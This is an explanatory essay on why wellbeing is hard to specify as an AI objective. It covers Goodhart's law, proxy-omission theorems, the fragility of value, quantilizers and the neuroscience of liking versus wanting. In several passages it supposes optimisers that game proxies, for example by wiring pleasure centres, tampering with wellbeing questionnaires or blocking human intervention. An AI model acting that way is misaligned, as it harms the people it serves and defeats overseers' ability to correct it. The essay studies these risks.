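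The usual wording of Goodhart's law leaves open how bad the result will be. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which pushing the measure further does nothing for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it harms that goal. They prove that the outcome depends on the gap between the measure and the goal, especially on how often that gap is very large.

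Majka and El-Mhamdi write the measure *M* as the sum of the goal *G* and an error *ξ*:

*M* = *G* + *ξ*

Majka and El-Mhamdi represent optimisation by keeping only the outcomes whose score *M* is above some threshold, and then raising the threshold. Suppose an app scores thousands of possible evenings out by how much good they would do you. If the real benefits and the errors in the scores both follow bell curves, and the benefits vary more than the errors, the evenings with the highest scores really are very good. With independent errors and variances of 3 for the benefits and 1 for the errors, the real benefit of the top evenings averages roughly three quarters of their score. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign. Among the top evenings, the score hardly helps to tell which are better, but their average real benefit keeps rising with the threshold.

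The result is different when the errors have a heavy tail, so that enormous errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore. A very high score is then more likely to come from an enormous error than from a wonderful evening. In one example, the largest errors also tend to occur where the real benefit is small, and the real benefit falls to its minimum as the threshold rises.

A machine that can put a wire in someone's pleasure centre, or tamper with the questionnaire that measures their wellbeing, can raise their wellbeing score enormously without a matching gain in wellbeing. An app that chooses between restaurants and concerts will probably never make an error that large.

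### Attributes that compete for resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when a measure leaves something out. In its model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Limited resources stop all the attributes from rising together, and each has a minimum value. The person gives a robot a proxy that depends on only *J* of the *L* attributes, and the robot gradually changes the world to raise the proxy.

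Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the robot's goal will be at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its goal, so the state would not be final. The machine that filled an elderly man's day with comedies reduced his daughter's visits in this way. The theorem does not imply that the final state is bad. If the family had set the minimum at six hours a day with his daughter, he might be content.

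The second theorem gives the conditions under which the person is certain to lose. Pick any level of utility, however low. Optimising the proxy will eventually push the person's utility down to that level or below it if two conditions hold:

- For every level of utility, the set of feasible states that reach it is compact (closed and bounded). Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
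- At least one omitted attribute has a sufficiently low floor.

When both conditions hold, the loss occurs no matter which attributes the person includes in the proxy or which algorithm the robot uses. Without the first condition, the loss is no longer guaranteed, because the robot can optimise at least one proxy while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level. The theorem gives exact conditions for what Russell said "often" happens when variables are missing from an objective.

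Diminishing returns are the usual reason the first condition holds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under some technical assumptions, it holds if the benefit of slightly increasing an attribute, relative to the resources it takes, shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. The tenth comedy of the day adds less than the first, and each further hour taken from the daughter is a greater loss than the one before.

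In one example of the model, a website recommends content to its users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the wellbeing of the community. Revenue is easy to measure and community wellbeing is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. Total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls below its starting point. The same happens whichever two attributes the proxy includes.

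Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two solutions. The first is for the robot to hold every omitted attribute at its present level, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain, though it is hard to make a robot preserve things that nobody has listed. The second is for the person to keep changing the proxy. If the proxy contains the attributes the person cares about most at that moment, a robot that wastes no resources will make the person better off for a while. The person has to give it a new proxy or switch it off before the losses in other attributes start to outweigh the gains. This works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react and doesn't stop them from intervening.

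### Dividing 100 hours among five goods

How much harm an omission does depends on how the parts of wellbeing combine. Suppose a machine has 100 hours of help a month to give to a widow named Ruth, and five things matter in her life: health, comfort, learning, music and company. An even split gives her 20 hours of each. But the machine's score leaves out company, so it divides nearly all the hours equally among the other four. The table shows the value of Ruth's month under three assumptions about how the five things combine.

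| Value of the month | 20 hours of each | Company cut to 0.01 hours | Company cut to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of natural logarithms | 15.0 | 8.3 | Falls without limit |
| Sum of square roots | 22.4 | 20.1 | 20.0 |
| Plain sum | 100 | 100 | 100 |

If value is the sum of the logarithms, reducing Ruth's company to 36 seconds a month (0.01 hours) lowers it from 15.0 to 8.3, and it keeps falling without limit as company approaches zero. If value is the sum of the square roots, removing company altogether lowers it by only about 11 per cent. If value is a plain sum, it doesn't change, because an hour of music counts as much as an hour of company.

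The first two rows give different results because the formulas differ in how far more of the other goods can make up for the missing one. Both formulas have diminishing returns, so those do not explain the difference. Under the square roots, the machine could fully make up for Ruth's lack of company by raising its total help from 100 hours to 125. Under the logarithms, it would need about 535 hours in total if she had only 36 seconds of company, and no amount would be enough if she had none. In the terms of the second theorem, the square-root formula has a floor that is too high for a catastrophe, because company cannot go below zero and zero is not very bad under that formula.

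Wellbeing is fragile to the extent that its parts cannot replace one another. Real lives seem to contain some goods that can be replaced and some that cannot. Many people live very well without caring about music, but it is hard to imagine what could make up for unending agony or the loss of consciousness. A designer could protect Ruth by guaranteeing her a minimum of each good (see "Proposed targets other than pleasure and present desires"), but only if the designer had thought to include company among those goods.

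### The fragility thesis

Yudkowsky thinks several human values are irreplaceable. His *Value is Fragile* (2009) argues that a future not shaped by a goal system that has reliably inherited human values in detail "will contain almost nothing of worth". This claim of fragility differs from the complexity of value, which he defines as the thesis that no simple goal captures what we want an AI to want. A stew with twenty ingredients is complex but survives without the bay leaf, while a four-digit door code is simple but fails if one digit is wrong.

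The best-known example in *Value is Fragile* is boredom, by which Yudkowsky means our desire not to keep doing the same thing. He imagines a mind that has almost all human values but lacks this one. It works out the best possible experience according to everything else people care about, then spends the rest of time "replaying a single highly optimized experience, over and over and over again". Unlike the machine in the superoptimiser test, which was given only one value, this mind has nearly all of them, yet hardly anyone would choose the result.

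Yudkowsky describes a mind that wants all the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they refer to anything real. It would forever feel that it had made a great discovery or helped a friend without doing either. He also describes a machine that values everything except subjective experience. It would make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though he says he doesn't know whether such a machine is possible. His *In Praise of Boredom* names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three qualities whose loss would do the most damage. The thesis is that more than one omission would be fatal on its own, not that every omission would be.

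Human beings want a steady supply of novelty for its own sake, which Yudkowsky regards as a peculiarity of our evolution that other minds need not share. Any intelligent mind has a reason to try new things, since it might otherwise miss better options. But Yudkowsky argues that an efficient optimiser needs to explore only until further searching stops being worthwhile. After that, it gains most by repeating the best option it has found.

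The boredom example depends on a view about what is good for people. The mind in the story is not bored, and every moment feels as good to it as the first, so a hedonist could accept the repetition as long as the repeated experience is the most pleasant one available. The example is persuasive to people who think variety is part of a good life whether or not anyone misses it. For them, no amount of repetition can replace variety.

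### Missing values and slightly wrong ones

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, doubts in *But exactly how complex and fragile* (2019) that a real machine would make errors like these. She points out that in the stock examples, a person writes down a list of values and forgets one completely. Someone describing a face from memory may similarly forget to mention nostrils, but a modern system that has learned from pictures of faces will usually produce something very facelike, even if it is not perfect. Grace suspects that a system that learned what flourishing looks like from many examples would likewise get its values slightly wrong throughout, rather than miss one entirely.

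A similar doubt applies to the theorem about proxies. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports Neth's 2026 objection that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only proxies that ignore some attributes. A simplified proxy might take account of all of them.

Cross and colleagues examined proxies of this kind, which rise whenever any attribute rises but may trade the attributes off at the wrong rates. They proved that such a proxy can still lead to the worst state on the frontier, which is the set of states where no attribute can rise unless another falls. In one of their examples, researchers train an agent running a restaurant to care about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. If the agent values extra meals far more highly, relative to satisfaction, than people do, it can still buy the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction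 completely. In Ruth's case, a machine that maximised the sum of the logarithms but gave company a hundredth of the weight of the other goods would allot her about 15 minutes of company a month.

A machine that ranks most situations as people do can still be dangerous, because an optimiser chooses the situation it has overrated. Cross and colleagues imagine an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction, with four possible settings, one of which makes two trains collide. If the agent ranks the other three settings as people do but mistakenly gives the collision the highest value, it will choose the collision.

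These results show that disaster is possible but not that it is likely. In a more general version of the railway case, Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic set of values can pass any test that allows even a tiny rate of disagreement. They construct it by adding an extremely narrow spike of value at the worst state of the world. Cross's *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, a plain-language account of the work, concedes that a machine would not naturally learn such values. It also explains that the probability of catastrophe is hard to estimate because one would have to assume that training favours simpler values, and different ways of measuring simplicity can make the probability as large or as small as one likes. The theorems are therefore consistent with Grace's guess about learned values but do not establish it. "Teaching a machine to recognise happiness, and making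 it care" covers the evidence on learning.

Grace considers a second objection perhaps more important. The fragility argument seems to assume that an AI takes over the world suddenly and keeps its first set of values forever. If AI systems instead become a large part of the world while people go on modifying and replacing them, the outcome depends on whether people correct the errors faster than the systems gain influence. Companies and political movements already pursue aims that differ from everybody's good, and laws and social pressure imperfectly restrain them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model supports this objection, since regularly correcting the proxy removes the guaranteed loss. But correction does this only while the machine acts slowly and leaves people in charge, so Grace's optimism depends on the same two conditions.

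### Complex values and simple outcomes

Even if human values are complex, a machine may not need all of them. Wei Dai's *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* (2010) describes an alien that has all the values of a typical human plus an overwhelming wish to fill the universe with matter arranged to produce orgasmic pleasure. While it can't fulfill this wish, the alien behaves much like anyone else. If it gives all its values to a superintelligent machine, the future will be very simple, even though those values are even more complex than ours.

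Dai, a computer engineer, suspects that people may resemble this alien more than they realise. Many of our desires are easy to satisfy. Someone with a dozen close friends has little use for a million more. Perhaps only a few of our values would keep absorbing resources on the scale of a galaxy. If so, a machine with only those values could get us almost everything we want, and a programmer might be able to write them down by hand.

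Dai adds that this works only if values add together. If they multiply, leaving out even a value that needs few resources can ruin everything, just as a single zero makes a whole product zero. The two formulas for Ruth's month differed in the same way, because multiplying the hours of each good ranks months in the same order as adding their logarithms. Dai and Yudkowsky therefore disagree more about whether the things people value can make up for one another than about how many there are.

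### Optimising less hard

Even when a good is irreplaceable, a moderate cut to it can do little harm. Under the logarithmic formula, cutting Ruth's company from 20 hours to 10 and sharing the freed hours among the other goods lowers the value of her month only from 15.0 to 14.8. Nearly all the damage comes from losing the last few hours of company, which only a machine that raises its score as far as possible will take away.

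Researchers have designed alternatives to maximisers with this in mind. In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of actions instead of choosing the single best. Suppose human carers would draw up 1,000 monthly plans for Ruth, and the highest-scoring one is an unusual plan with no company in it. A maximiser would choose that plan. A quantilizer that picked from the top tenth would choose it one time in a hundred. Cross and colleagues conclude from their theorems that designs that limit optimisation in this way deserve attention, because training before release cannot rule out every catastrophic set of values.

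The quantilizer also passes up excellent plans that no carer would have thought of, and its protection depends on the list of plans. If carers often forgot about company, the top tenth could be full of plans without it. Still, the fragility thesis is about what happens when something optimises the wrong values very hard, and it gives much less reason to fear a system that only recommends a better-than-average month.

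### Whether a very good future is a narrow target

Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to make the long-term future go well, revived the debate in 2025 with a series of essays on "better futures". One of them, *No Easy Eutopia*, asks how much of the value that humanity could achieve would be lost in a future that merely seems wonderful. It describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who are free to live almost as they like, with little suffering among animals and no war. The essay argues that one flaw that nobody living there notices could remove most of the value from this future, even though many people would think it close to the best possible outcome.

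Several of its examples concern wellbeing. A future society might fill the world with "happiness machines", beings in constant bliss with no autonomy or growth. If an objective-list theory is true, that future lacks nearly everything that matters. But if hedonism is true, a society of scholars, artists and devoted friends might be a great waste, because the same resources could have supported far more bliss. A future might also lack variety. If trillions of people lived almost identical lives, each as good as a life can be, the repetition in Yudkowsky's boredom example would occur across the population, even if nobody lived the same day twice.

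The essay illustrates this with a simple model in which the value of a future is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The factors average 0.5, but the value of the future averages only about 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the others has a value of 0.034, and only about one in a thousand reaches 0.48.

The model shows clearly what follows if the parts of wellbeing are multiplied together, but it gives no reason to think they should be. Forethought supports this assumption with the example of a person whose life is going very well except for chronic pain or severe depression. That person's overall wellbeing may be closer to an average person's than to that of the most fortunate. This is plausible, but an average life is far above zero. The example therefore suggests that good health and company partly make up for pain,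 a result between those of the two formulas for Ruth.

Much of the essay's case that a near-best future is a narrow target also doesn't depend on omitted goods. On some moral views, value grows in proportion to the resources used well. A perfect society that filled only our galaxy would then achieve about one 20-billionth of what was possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Someone who doubts that bigger is always better can set this argument aside. Forethought replies that many views that cap value are demanding in another way, because even a tiny proportion of very bad things would spoil the result. It finds only a small group of views on which a near-best future is easy to reach, and considers them implausible.

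People may well hit a narrow target if they aim for it. Forethought's companion essay *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aeroplanes are everywhere because engineers were trying to build them. But engineers can see whether a machine flies. People trying to improve wellbeing might not notice that a part of it was missing, because the inhabitants of a flawed utopia could be entirely satisfied.

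In the 2026 *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse, who wrote *No Easy Eutopia* with the philosopher William MacAskill, warned readers not to take its fractions of the best achievable value too gloomily. He notes that even our own world with all the harm and pain removed might achieve only a tiny fraction of that value, though a future described that way may sound barren. Yudkowsky's claim is much stronger. This common-sense utopia might miss nearly all of what was possible and still be far better to live in than the present world, whereas a universe without consciousness would have nobody in it to benefit.

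## Pleasure and wanting in the brain

In Muehlhauser and Helm's example, a programmer who wants to ensure that the future contains some enjoyment might define the machine's goal by the activity of hedonic hotspots, small brain regions that add a "pleasure gloss" to sensations. This account of pleasure comes largely from Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, whose experiments also show how easily such a definition could go wrong. Partly separate brain systems produce liking, the pleasure taken in a thing, and wanting, the motivation to get it. For years most researchers mistook one for the other.

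### Rats without dopamine and mice with too much

If a rat presses a lever for sugar, eats it and chooses it over plain food, it evidently wants sugar. Researchers used to infer that it also liked sugar to the same degree. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, object that such tests cannot show whether an animal's wanting and liking ever differ, because the tests only infer liking from wanting.

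Berridge's laboratory measures liking by running a solution into a rat's mouth through a tube and filming its face. A sweet taste makes the rat stick out its tongue rhythmically and sometimes lick its paws, while a bitter one makes it gape and shake its head. Human babies make similar faces on the day they are born. The rat doesn't have to do anything to get the liquid, so its face shows how it reacts to the taste, not how hard it would work for the liquid.

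In the 1980s most neuroscientists believed that dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells, produced pleasure. Roy Wise, the best-known advocate of this view, wrote that the brain turns dopamine signals into "pleasure, euphoria, and 'yumminess'". In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge (2018) recalls that he mostly believed this too, until he tested it by observing rats' facial expressions.

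The test used a poison that destroys dopamine neurons. Rats treated with it can still walk, chew and swallow, but they ignore food and will starve unless somebody feeds them. If dopamine produced pleasure, sugar should no longer have tasted good to them. In an early study, rats that had lost 85 per cent of their dopamine on average still made normal faces at sweet, sour and bitter tastes.

The older theory could still be right if the remaining dopamine was enough for pleasure, or if the faces had become brainstem reflexes, cut off from the higher regions that register whether something is pleasant. Berridge and Robinson therefore destroyed up to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant regions, and the rats still made normal faces. The rats also learned normally to dislike a taste, which animals cannot do once surgeons have disconnected the higher regions. The sedative diazepam, which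 makes food tastier to ordinary rats, had the same effect on these rats.

Too much dopamine increases wanting but, again, has no effect on liking. *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards* (2003) describes mice with a mutation that leaves about 70 per cent more dopamine in the gaps between their brain cells. When the mice had to run down a corridor for something sweet, they set off sooner than normal mice, learned the task in fewer trials, paused less and were harder to distract. But when they tasted sugar, their faces showed no more pleasure than those of normal mice. In another of Berridge's experiments, an electrode in the hypothalamus made rats eat greedily while the current was on. Their faces showed no extra liking and, if anything, more disgust.

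These results are strong for tastes. They say less about the enjoyment of music or friendship, for which a rat has no telltale face.

### Hotspots and the pleasure gloss

To find what produces liking, if not dopamine, Berridge's group injected tiny amounts of various drugs at different points in rats' brains and watched how the rats reacted to sugar. At a few points, called hotspots, chemicals related to opium or cannabis doubled or tripled the liking reactions. The same injection a short distance away, even within the same brain structure, often increased only wanting. Dopamine injected into a hotspot has no effect on liking. Each hotspot occupies about a cubic millimetre in a rat, and Berridge expects a human one to fill about a cubic centimetre, based on the difference in brain size.

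Murata and Berridge (2026), in *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, identified another hedonic hotspot in the olfactory tubercle, a region near the base of the forebrain that receives signals about smell. They injected three drugs, on separate days, into the inner part of the tubercle in 13 rats and the outer part in 12, and then gave the rats weak sugar water. The table shows the number of liking reactions after each drug as a percentage of the number the same rats made after an inactive injection.

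| Drug | Inner part | Outer part |
|---|---|---|
| DAMGO (acts like an opioid) | 173% | 61% |
| Orexin (a brain chemical) | 183% | No significant change |
| Muscimol (quietens neurons) | 198% | No significant change |

The outer part appears to be a "coldspot", where the opioid makes sugar less pleasant. Murata and Berridge also watched the rats between the injection and the sugar water and saw no liking reactions, so the drugs made a sweet taste more pleasant but produced no sign of pleasure by themselves.

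This is what we would expect if pleasure is a gloss that the brain adds to sensations, rather than a sensation itself. The tenth spoonful of a rich pudding tastes as sweet as the first but is less pleasant. On the gloss view, one pattern of brain activity represents the sweetness, and a hotspot controls further activity that makes it pleasant. If that is right, a machine could change how much people enjoy their lives without changing anything that happens in them.

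The experiments roughly doubled a rat's enjoyment of something it already liked, which is far less than the superoptimiser would do by making a stubbed toe delightful. Pleasure may also be harder to increase than the discovery of a few hotspots suggests. According to Berridge, the hotspots have to act together, so suppressing one while stimulating another cancels the increase in liking, though wanting may still rise. He thinks this fragility may explain why intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires. Murata and Berridge looked for signs that their new hotspot activates the others, but the increases they found in two of them were not statistically significant after correction for the 22 regions examined.

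### Wanting what was never pleasant

The body can make a disgusting sensation pleasant, which the drugs did not do. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, used this effect to test whether an animal can want something it has never enjoyed.

Researchers trained rats with three metal levers that slid out of the wall. One lever appeared just before a squirt of water about three times as salty as the sea went into the rat's mouth. Another appeared before sugar water, and the third predicted nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats nibbled the sugar lever and shrank from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

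One night the researchers injected the rats with drugs that drained their bodies of salt. The rats had never been short of salt before, because laboratory food contains plenty. The next day the levers appeared again, but no salt or sugar followed. The first time the salt lever slid out, the rats went straight to it, sniffed it and gnawed it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers didn't change.

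When the rats tasted the salt water later in the session, their faces showed about 40 times as much liking for it as before. But they had rushed to the lever before they could learn that they now liked the taste. Their wanting cannot have been a memory of pleasure, because all their memories of the taste were unpleasant. Once their salt levels recovered, the lever lost much of its attraction, again without the rats having a new taste of the salt water.

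The experiment shows that wanting can arise before an animal has learned to like something, which refutes the common assumption that we want only what has pleased us in the past. It does not show wanting without any liking, because more than 80 per cent of the rats also made some liking faces at the lever itself, as if the prospect of salt had become pleasant.

It is unclear whether people would do the same. *Salt need needs investigation* finds no reliable study in which people short of salt spontaneously wanted it. Berridge suggests that they need a reminder, such as the taste of something salty, after which some people have eaten salt by the handful.

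### Dopamine in people

For about ten years, the evidence for the distinction between liking and wanting came only from animals. Since about 2000, several studies have found that drugs or diets that reduce dopamine's effects make people say they want food, cocaine or heroin less, but don't lower their ratings of how pleasant they are. Similarly, the medicine L-DOPA produces surges of dopamine without making people report more pleasure.

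Opioids seem to matter for pleasure in humans, as they do in rats. In *Hedonic processing in humans is mediated by an opioidergic mechanism*, Buchel, Miedl and Sprenger (2018) gave people naloxone, which blocks opioid receptors, and showed them erotic pictures or symbols of money. The drug reduced their pleasure in the erotic pictures more than in the symbols. It also dampened activity in several brain regions when people received the reward, but not while they anticipated it.

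Some of the human evidence comes from a side effect of treatment for Parkinson's disease. Some newer medicines act directly on dopamine receptors, and Berridge reports that 15 per cent or more of the patients who take them develop compulsions to gamble, shop, have sex or pursue a hobby. These patients don't seem to enjoy the activities more than before, and many find the urges disturbing. The compulsions usually fade when doctors reduce the dose.

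Brain stimulation can produce sudden urges too. In one case, doctors switched on an electrode that activates an input to a woman's dopamine system, and she talked without stopping. With further stimulation, she tried to embrace and kiss people, and the neurologists who published the case reported that she was in love with two neurologists. Just after his electrode was switched on, a man in Germany remarked that he was in Cologne and had never seen its cathedral, and he went to see it the next day. In earlier decades, psychiatric patients with electrodes had repeatedly pressed a button to stimulate themselves, much as rats press levers. *Endogenous opioids in the olfactory tubercle* explains that researchers first interpreted the rats' lever pressing as a sign of intense pleasure and later as a sign of wanting.

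Addiction may be a lasting version of the same state. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 years on*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) argue that drugs can make a vulnerable person's dopamine system permanently over-reactive, so that seeing a syringe or a familiar street corner sets off a powerful urge even if the person no longer enjoys the drug. (This is Terry Robinson, not the Mike Robinson of the salt experiment.) Their theory explains why people relapse months after withdrawal ends and why nicotine, which gives little pleasure, is so hard to give up. They use "wanting what hurts" for an extreme state, induced by manipulating the brain, in which an individual intensely wants something that causes only pain.

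This evidence has limits. The two electrode stories are reports of single patients, and it was the neurologists who decided that the woman was in love. Parkinson's disease itself damages the dopamine system, so patients may respond to the medicines differently from healthy people. Other researchers explain addiction by the misery of withdrawal, by habit or by weakened self-control, and more than one of these could be true. Cocaine and amphetamine raise dopamine and also make people euphoric, which Berridge and Robinson listed in 1998 as a possible problem for their theory. Berridge replies that blocking dopamine leaves people's enjoyment of cocaine intact, so the euphoria probably comes from something else the drug does. Researchers outside his laboratory still use the distinction between pleasure and wanting. *The Endogenous Opioid System in Compulsive Eating*, a review from 2026, relies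 on it to explain why people overeat food that they don't especially enjoy.

### The dopamine drip

If Berridge is right, an AI that tried to keep everyone blissful with a drip of dopamine, as people often imagine, would make them crave things without enjoying them more.

It would not even produce a steady craving. When his group kept dopamine high in rats' brains for an hour, the rats' wanting rose sharply each time a signal for sugar appeared and faded within about a minute of the signal going away. A person on the drip might sit calmly in an empty room, then feel an overwhelming urge at the sight of a biscuit tin or a betting advertisement, and get no extra pleasure from giving in.

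A machine told to maximise pleasure, and left to work out what pleasure is, could avoid this mistake by reading the same experiments and targeting the hotspots. The danger arises when the goal names a particular physical quantity. A careful programmer in 1990 who based the goal on the best neuroscience of the day would have chosen dopamine, because most experts then believed it was the chemical of pleasure. A strong optimiser with that goal would have given humanity the same compulsions as the Parkinson's patients. Muehlhauser and Helm's broad definition of pleasure, as anything that works as a reward signal, has the same flaw because it explicitly includes the human dopamine system.

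Desire-satisfaction theory has a similar problem. Berridge separates the urges that dopamine drives from what he calls cognitive wanting, which is based on a person's beliefs and plans. A man who has given up heroin may wholeheartedly want to stay off it and still feel a strong urge to use it when he meets his old dealer. An AI trying to satisfy his desires would have to know which of the two to count.

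### Habits, goals and reference points

Muehlhauser and Helm also argue from research on how brains value options before choosing between them. The brain appears to use at least two methods. Habit-based (or model-free) valuation favours whatever action brought a reward in the past. Goal-directed (or model-based) valuation judges an action by a mental picture of its result.

Suppose Martin takes a biscuit from the tin whenever he makes tea. One day he notices that the biscuits have gone stale. His goal-directed valuation of them drops, but he may still reach for one out of habit. Anyone who tried to read the value of a biscuit from Martin's brain would find two different values. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that this kind of competition may explain some of the inconsistency in people's choices, and that people might on reflection endorse only the goal-directed values ("Proposed targets other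 than pleasure and present desires" discusses whether a machine could extract them).

They describe the habit-based system as "blind" and "stupid" by comparison. The salt experiment suggests that the division is less clear. Habit would have kept the rats away from the lever, and so would a plan based on their memory of the salt as disgusting. An urge sent them to the salt they needed, and Berridge concludes that such urges "can sometimes be smarter than a cognitive system". But such urges also drive addicts to relapse. A designer therefore can't safely assume that one of the brain's systems holds a person's real values and the others are noise.

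Brains also seem to measure value from a reference point that moves. Muehlhauser and Helm cite studies in which it shifted with what people were looking at and with whether they thought of an object as their own. Expectations often have a similar effect in everyday life. A £300 bonus delights an employee who expected nothing and disappoints one who expected £500. If an optimiser's objective were a brain signal that registers how much better things are than expected, it could score very well by keeping people's conditions poor and occasionally making a small improvement.

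Muehlhauser and Helm conclude that human values, as the brain encodes them, are "dynamic, complex, and difficult to specify". The evidence supports this as a claim about the brain, but it is weaker support for the claim that what people value is complex, because a complicated mechanism can serve a simple end. For example, the body sweats, shivers and redirects blood to keep its temperature near a single target, 37 degrees. Muehlhauser and Helm also acknowledge that much was unknown when they wrote, including how the brain decides which options to consider and how it trades one good against another. Still, the studies show that a programmer could not simply look up a person's values in the brain and copy them.

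### Measuring how good an experience feels

Bentham's sum requires a number for the intensity of each pleasure, but researchers have no agreed way to measure that intensity from the brain. Even in rats, they still rely on behaviour to measure it. In 2026, Murata and Berridge scored liking by going through videos of rats frame by frame and counting tongue and paw movements.

Scans can show which parts of the human brain become active when people find something pleasant. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* lists several, including areas of the cortex behind the eyes and regions deep in the brain. But its evidence on what causes pleasure, as opposed to what accompanies it, comes from rodents. The difference matters for an optimiser because stimulating a region that only registers pleasure might increase the activity seen on a scan without making anyone feel better.

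Researchers also disagree about what to check a brain measure against. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux holds that an emotion is always a conscious feeling and that the best evidence of it is what people say. Berridge thinks that emotional reactions can happen without being felt, and cites an experiment in which thirsty people saw happy, neutral or angry faces too briefly to notice them. The faces didn't change how people rated their own mood, but those who had seen happy faces poured and drank more of a fruit drink, and would pay more for it, than those who had seen neutral faces. Angry faces had the opposite effect.

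Both views make a hedonic goal hard to specify. If LeDoux is right, researchers have to calibrate any brain measure against people's reports, so the measure will have the same faults as those reports (see "Momentary feelings, memories and ratings as measures of wellbeing"). If Berridge is right, a machine that maximised the brain's liking reactions could produce a great deal of liking that nobody feels.

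It is also unclear whether there is one thing to measure. A hot bath, a good joke and the end of a long quarrel can all be pleasant, but it is hard to point to a feeling they share. *The Experience of Pleasure* says that the pleasures of food, sex, company and music differ in kind, but that a single brain circuit seems to take part in all of them. This is some evidence for a common quality, but a shared circuit might contribute to experiences that feel quite different. Some philosophers think that pleasures have no special feeling in common, and that to enjoy something is to experience it as good. If they are right, the intensity of a pleasure may be more like the strength of an opinion than the loudness of a sound, and adding up intensities across people would need further justification.

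A reliable measure would still be very useful. It could distinguish an addict's craving from enjoyment, which is often impossible from behaviour alone. It could also help patients who are conscious but cannot communicate. *Can they Feel?* examines whether such patients are capable of pleasure. Their doctors would want to know how good or bad their days are, and could act on the answer without a theory of the good life.

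An accurate measure of pleasure, however, would remove only one obstacle for a superoptimiser. It would prevent the mistake about dopamine and, if it also worked on minds unlike ours, it might stop the AI from filling the world with programs that feel nothing. It would not show that pleasure is all that matters to people, many of whom refuse the experience machine. It would also make the AI better at keeping everyone in bliss on the ground. Researchers could test the measure only on pleasures people now have, such as meals, music and the effects of known drugs. A superoptimiser would soon push brains into states nobody has ever been in, where nobody could tell whether a record reading meant extraordinary happiness or a fault in the measure.

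## Momentary feelings, memories and ratings as measures of wellbeing

Researchers cannot yet read the intensity of a pleasure from the brain, so a machine meant to improve people's lives would mostly have to ask them how their lives are going. Suppose it asks Helen about a week at the seaside. Her phone prompts her several times a day to rate how she feels at that moment. On the train home she rates the holiday as a whole, and a month later she rates her life. Even if Helen answers honestly every time and wants the machine to succeed, her answers can conflict about whether the holiday did her any good. A machine scored on one of these ratings could raise it while lowering the others.

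### Moments and memories

Experience sampling is the method closest to Bentham's sum. Researchers prompt people on their phones at random times of day and ask how they feel right then. Adding up these reports follows the rule that extra moments of misery should make an experience worse overall and extra moments of pleasure should make it better, which the psychologists Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) call temporal monotonicity. In their example of a course of painful daily injections, nine injections are worse than seven by the pain of two.

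Even a perfect record of someone's momentary feelings would leave out part of their wellbeing. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a woman in labour may be in great pain and extremely happy, and that an athlete may be proud of a session that hurt. People also enjoy scrolling through social media with a bag of crisps while knowing that it does them no good. A machine that scored Helen's life by the moment would advise her against her morning swim in a freezing sea unless it also counted how the swim improved the rest of her day.

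People's memories often break the rule of temporal monotonicity, which says that adding more pain to an experience makes it worse overall. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) asked 32 male students to hold a hand in cold water twice. In the short trial, the hand stayed in painfully cold 14 °C water for 60 seconds. In the long trial, the other hand did the same, then stayed in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which most of the students found less painful but still unpleasant. Later in the session, they had to choose which trial to repeat.

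Of the 32 students, 22 chose the long trial, even though it contained all the pain of the short one and more. On a discomfort meter that ran from 0 to 14, the average readings after a minute were almost the same in both trials (8.4 and 8.3), and they fell by an average of 2.7 points during the long trial's extra half-minute. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least 2 points, 17 preferred the long trial, while the other 11 students split almost evenly. Most of the students knew that the long trial had lasted longer, but on average the students rated it as causing less discomfort overall.

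The students' choice would make sense if they were willing to suffer a little more for a better memory. Kahneman and colleagues doubt that they were, because nobody mentioned such an advantage. They believe a student offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have taken it, though they did not test this.

### The peak-end rule

Kahneman and colleagues explain these choices by the peak-end rule, under which people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its last one. People give little weight to how long the experience lasted, a tendency psychologists call duration neglect.

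In an earlier study, people read a series of discomfort ratings that somebody had supposedly given every five minutes, and judged how bad the whole experience had been. They judged the series 2, 5, 8 to be much worse than 2, 5, 8, 4, even though the longer series has the same discomfort plus five more minutes of it. Suppose these are a patient's pain ratings during two versions of a medical procedure.

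| | Short version | Long version |
|---|---|---|
| Pain ratings | 2, 5, 8 | 2, 5, 8, 4 |
| Total pain | 15 | 19 |
| Average of peak and end | (8 + 8) ÷ 2 = 8 | (8 + 4) ÷ 2 = 6 |

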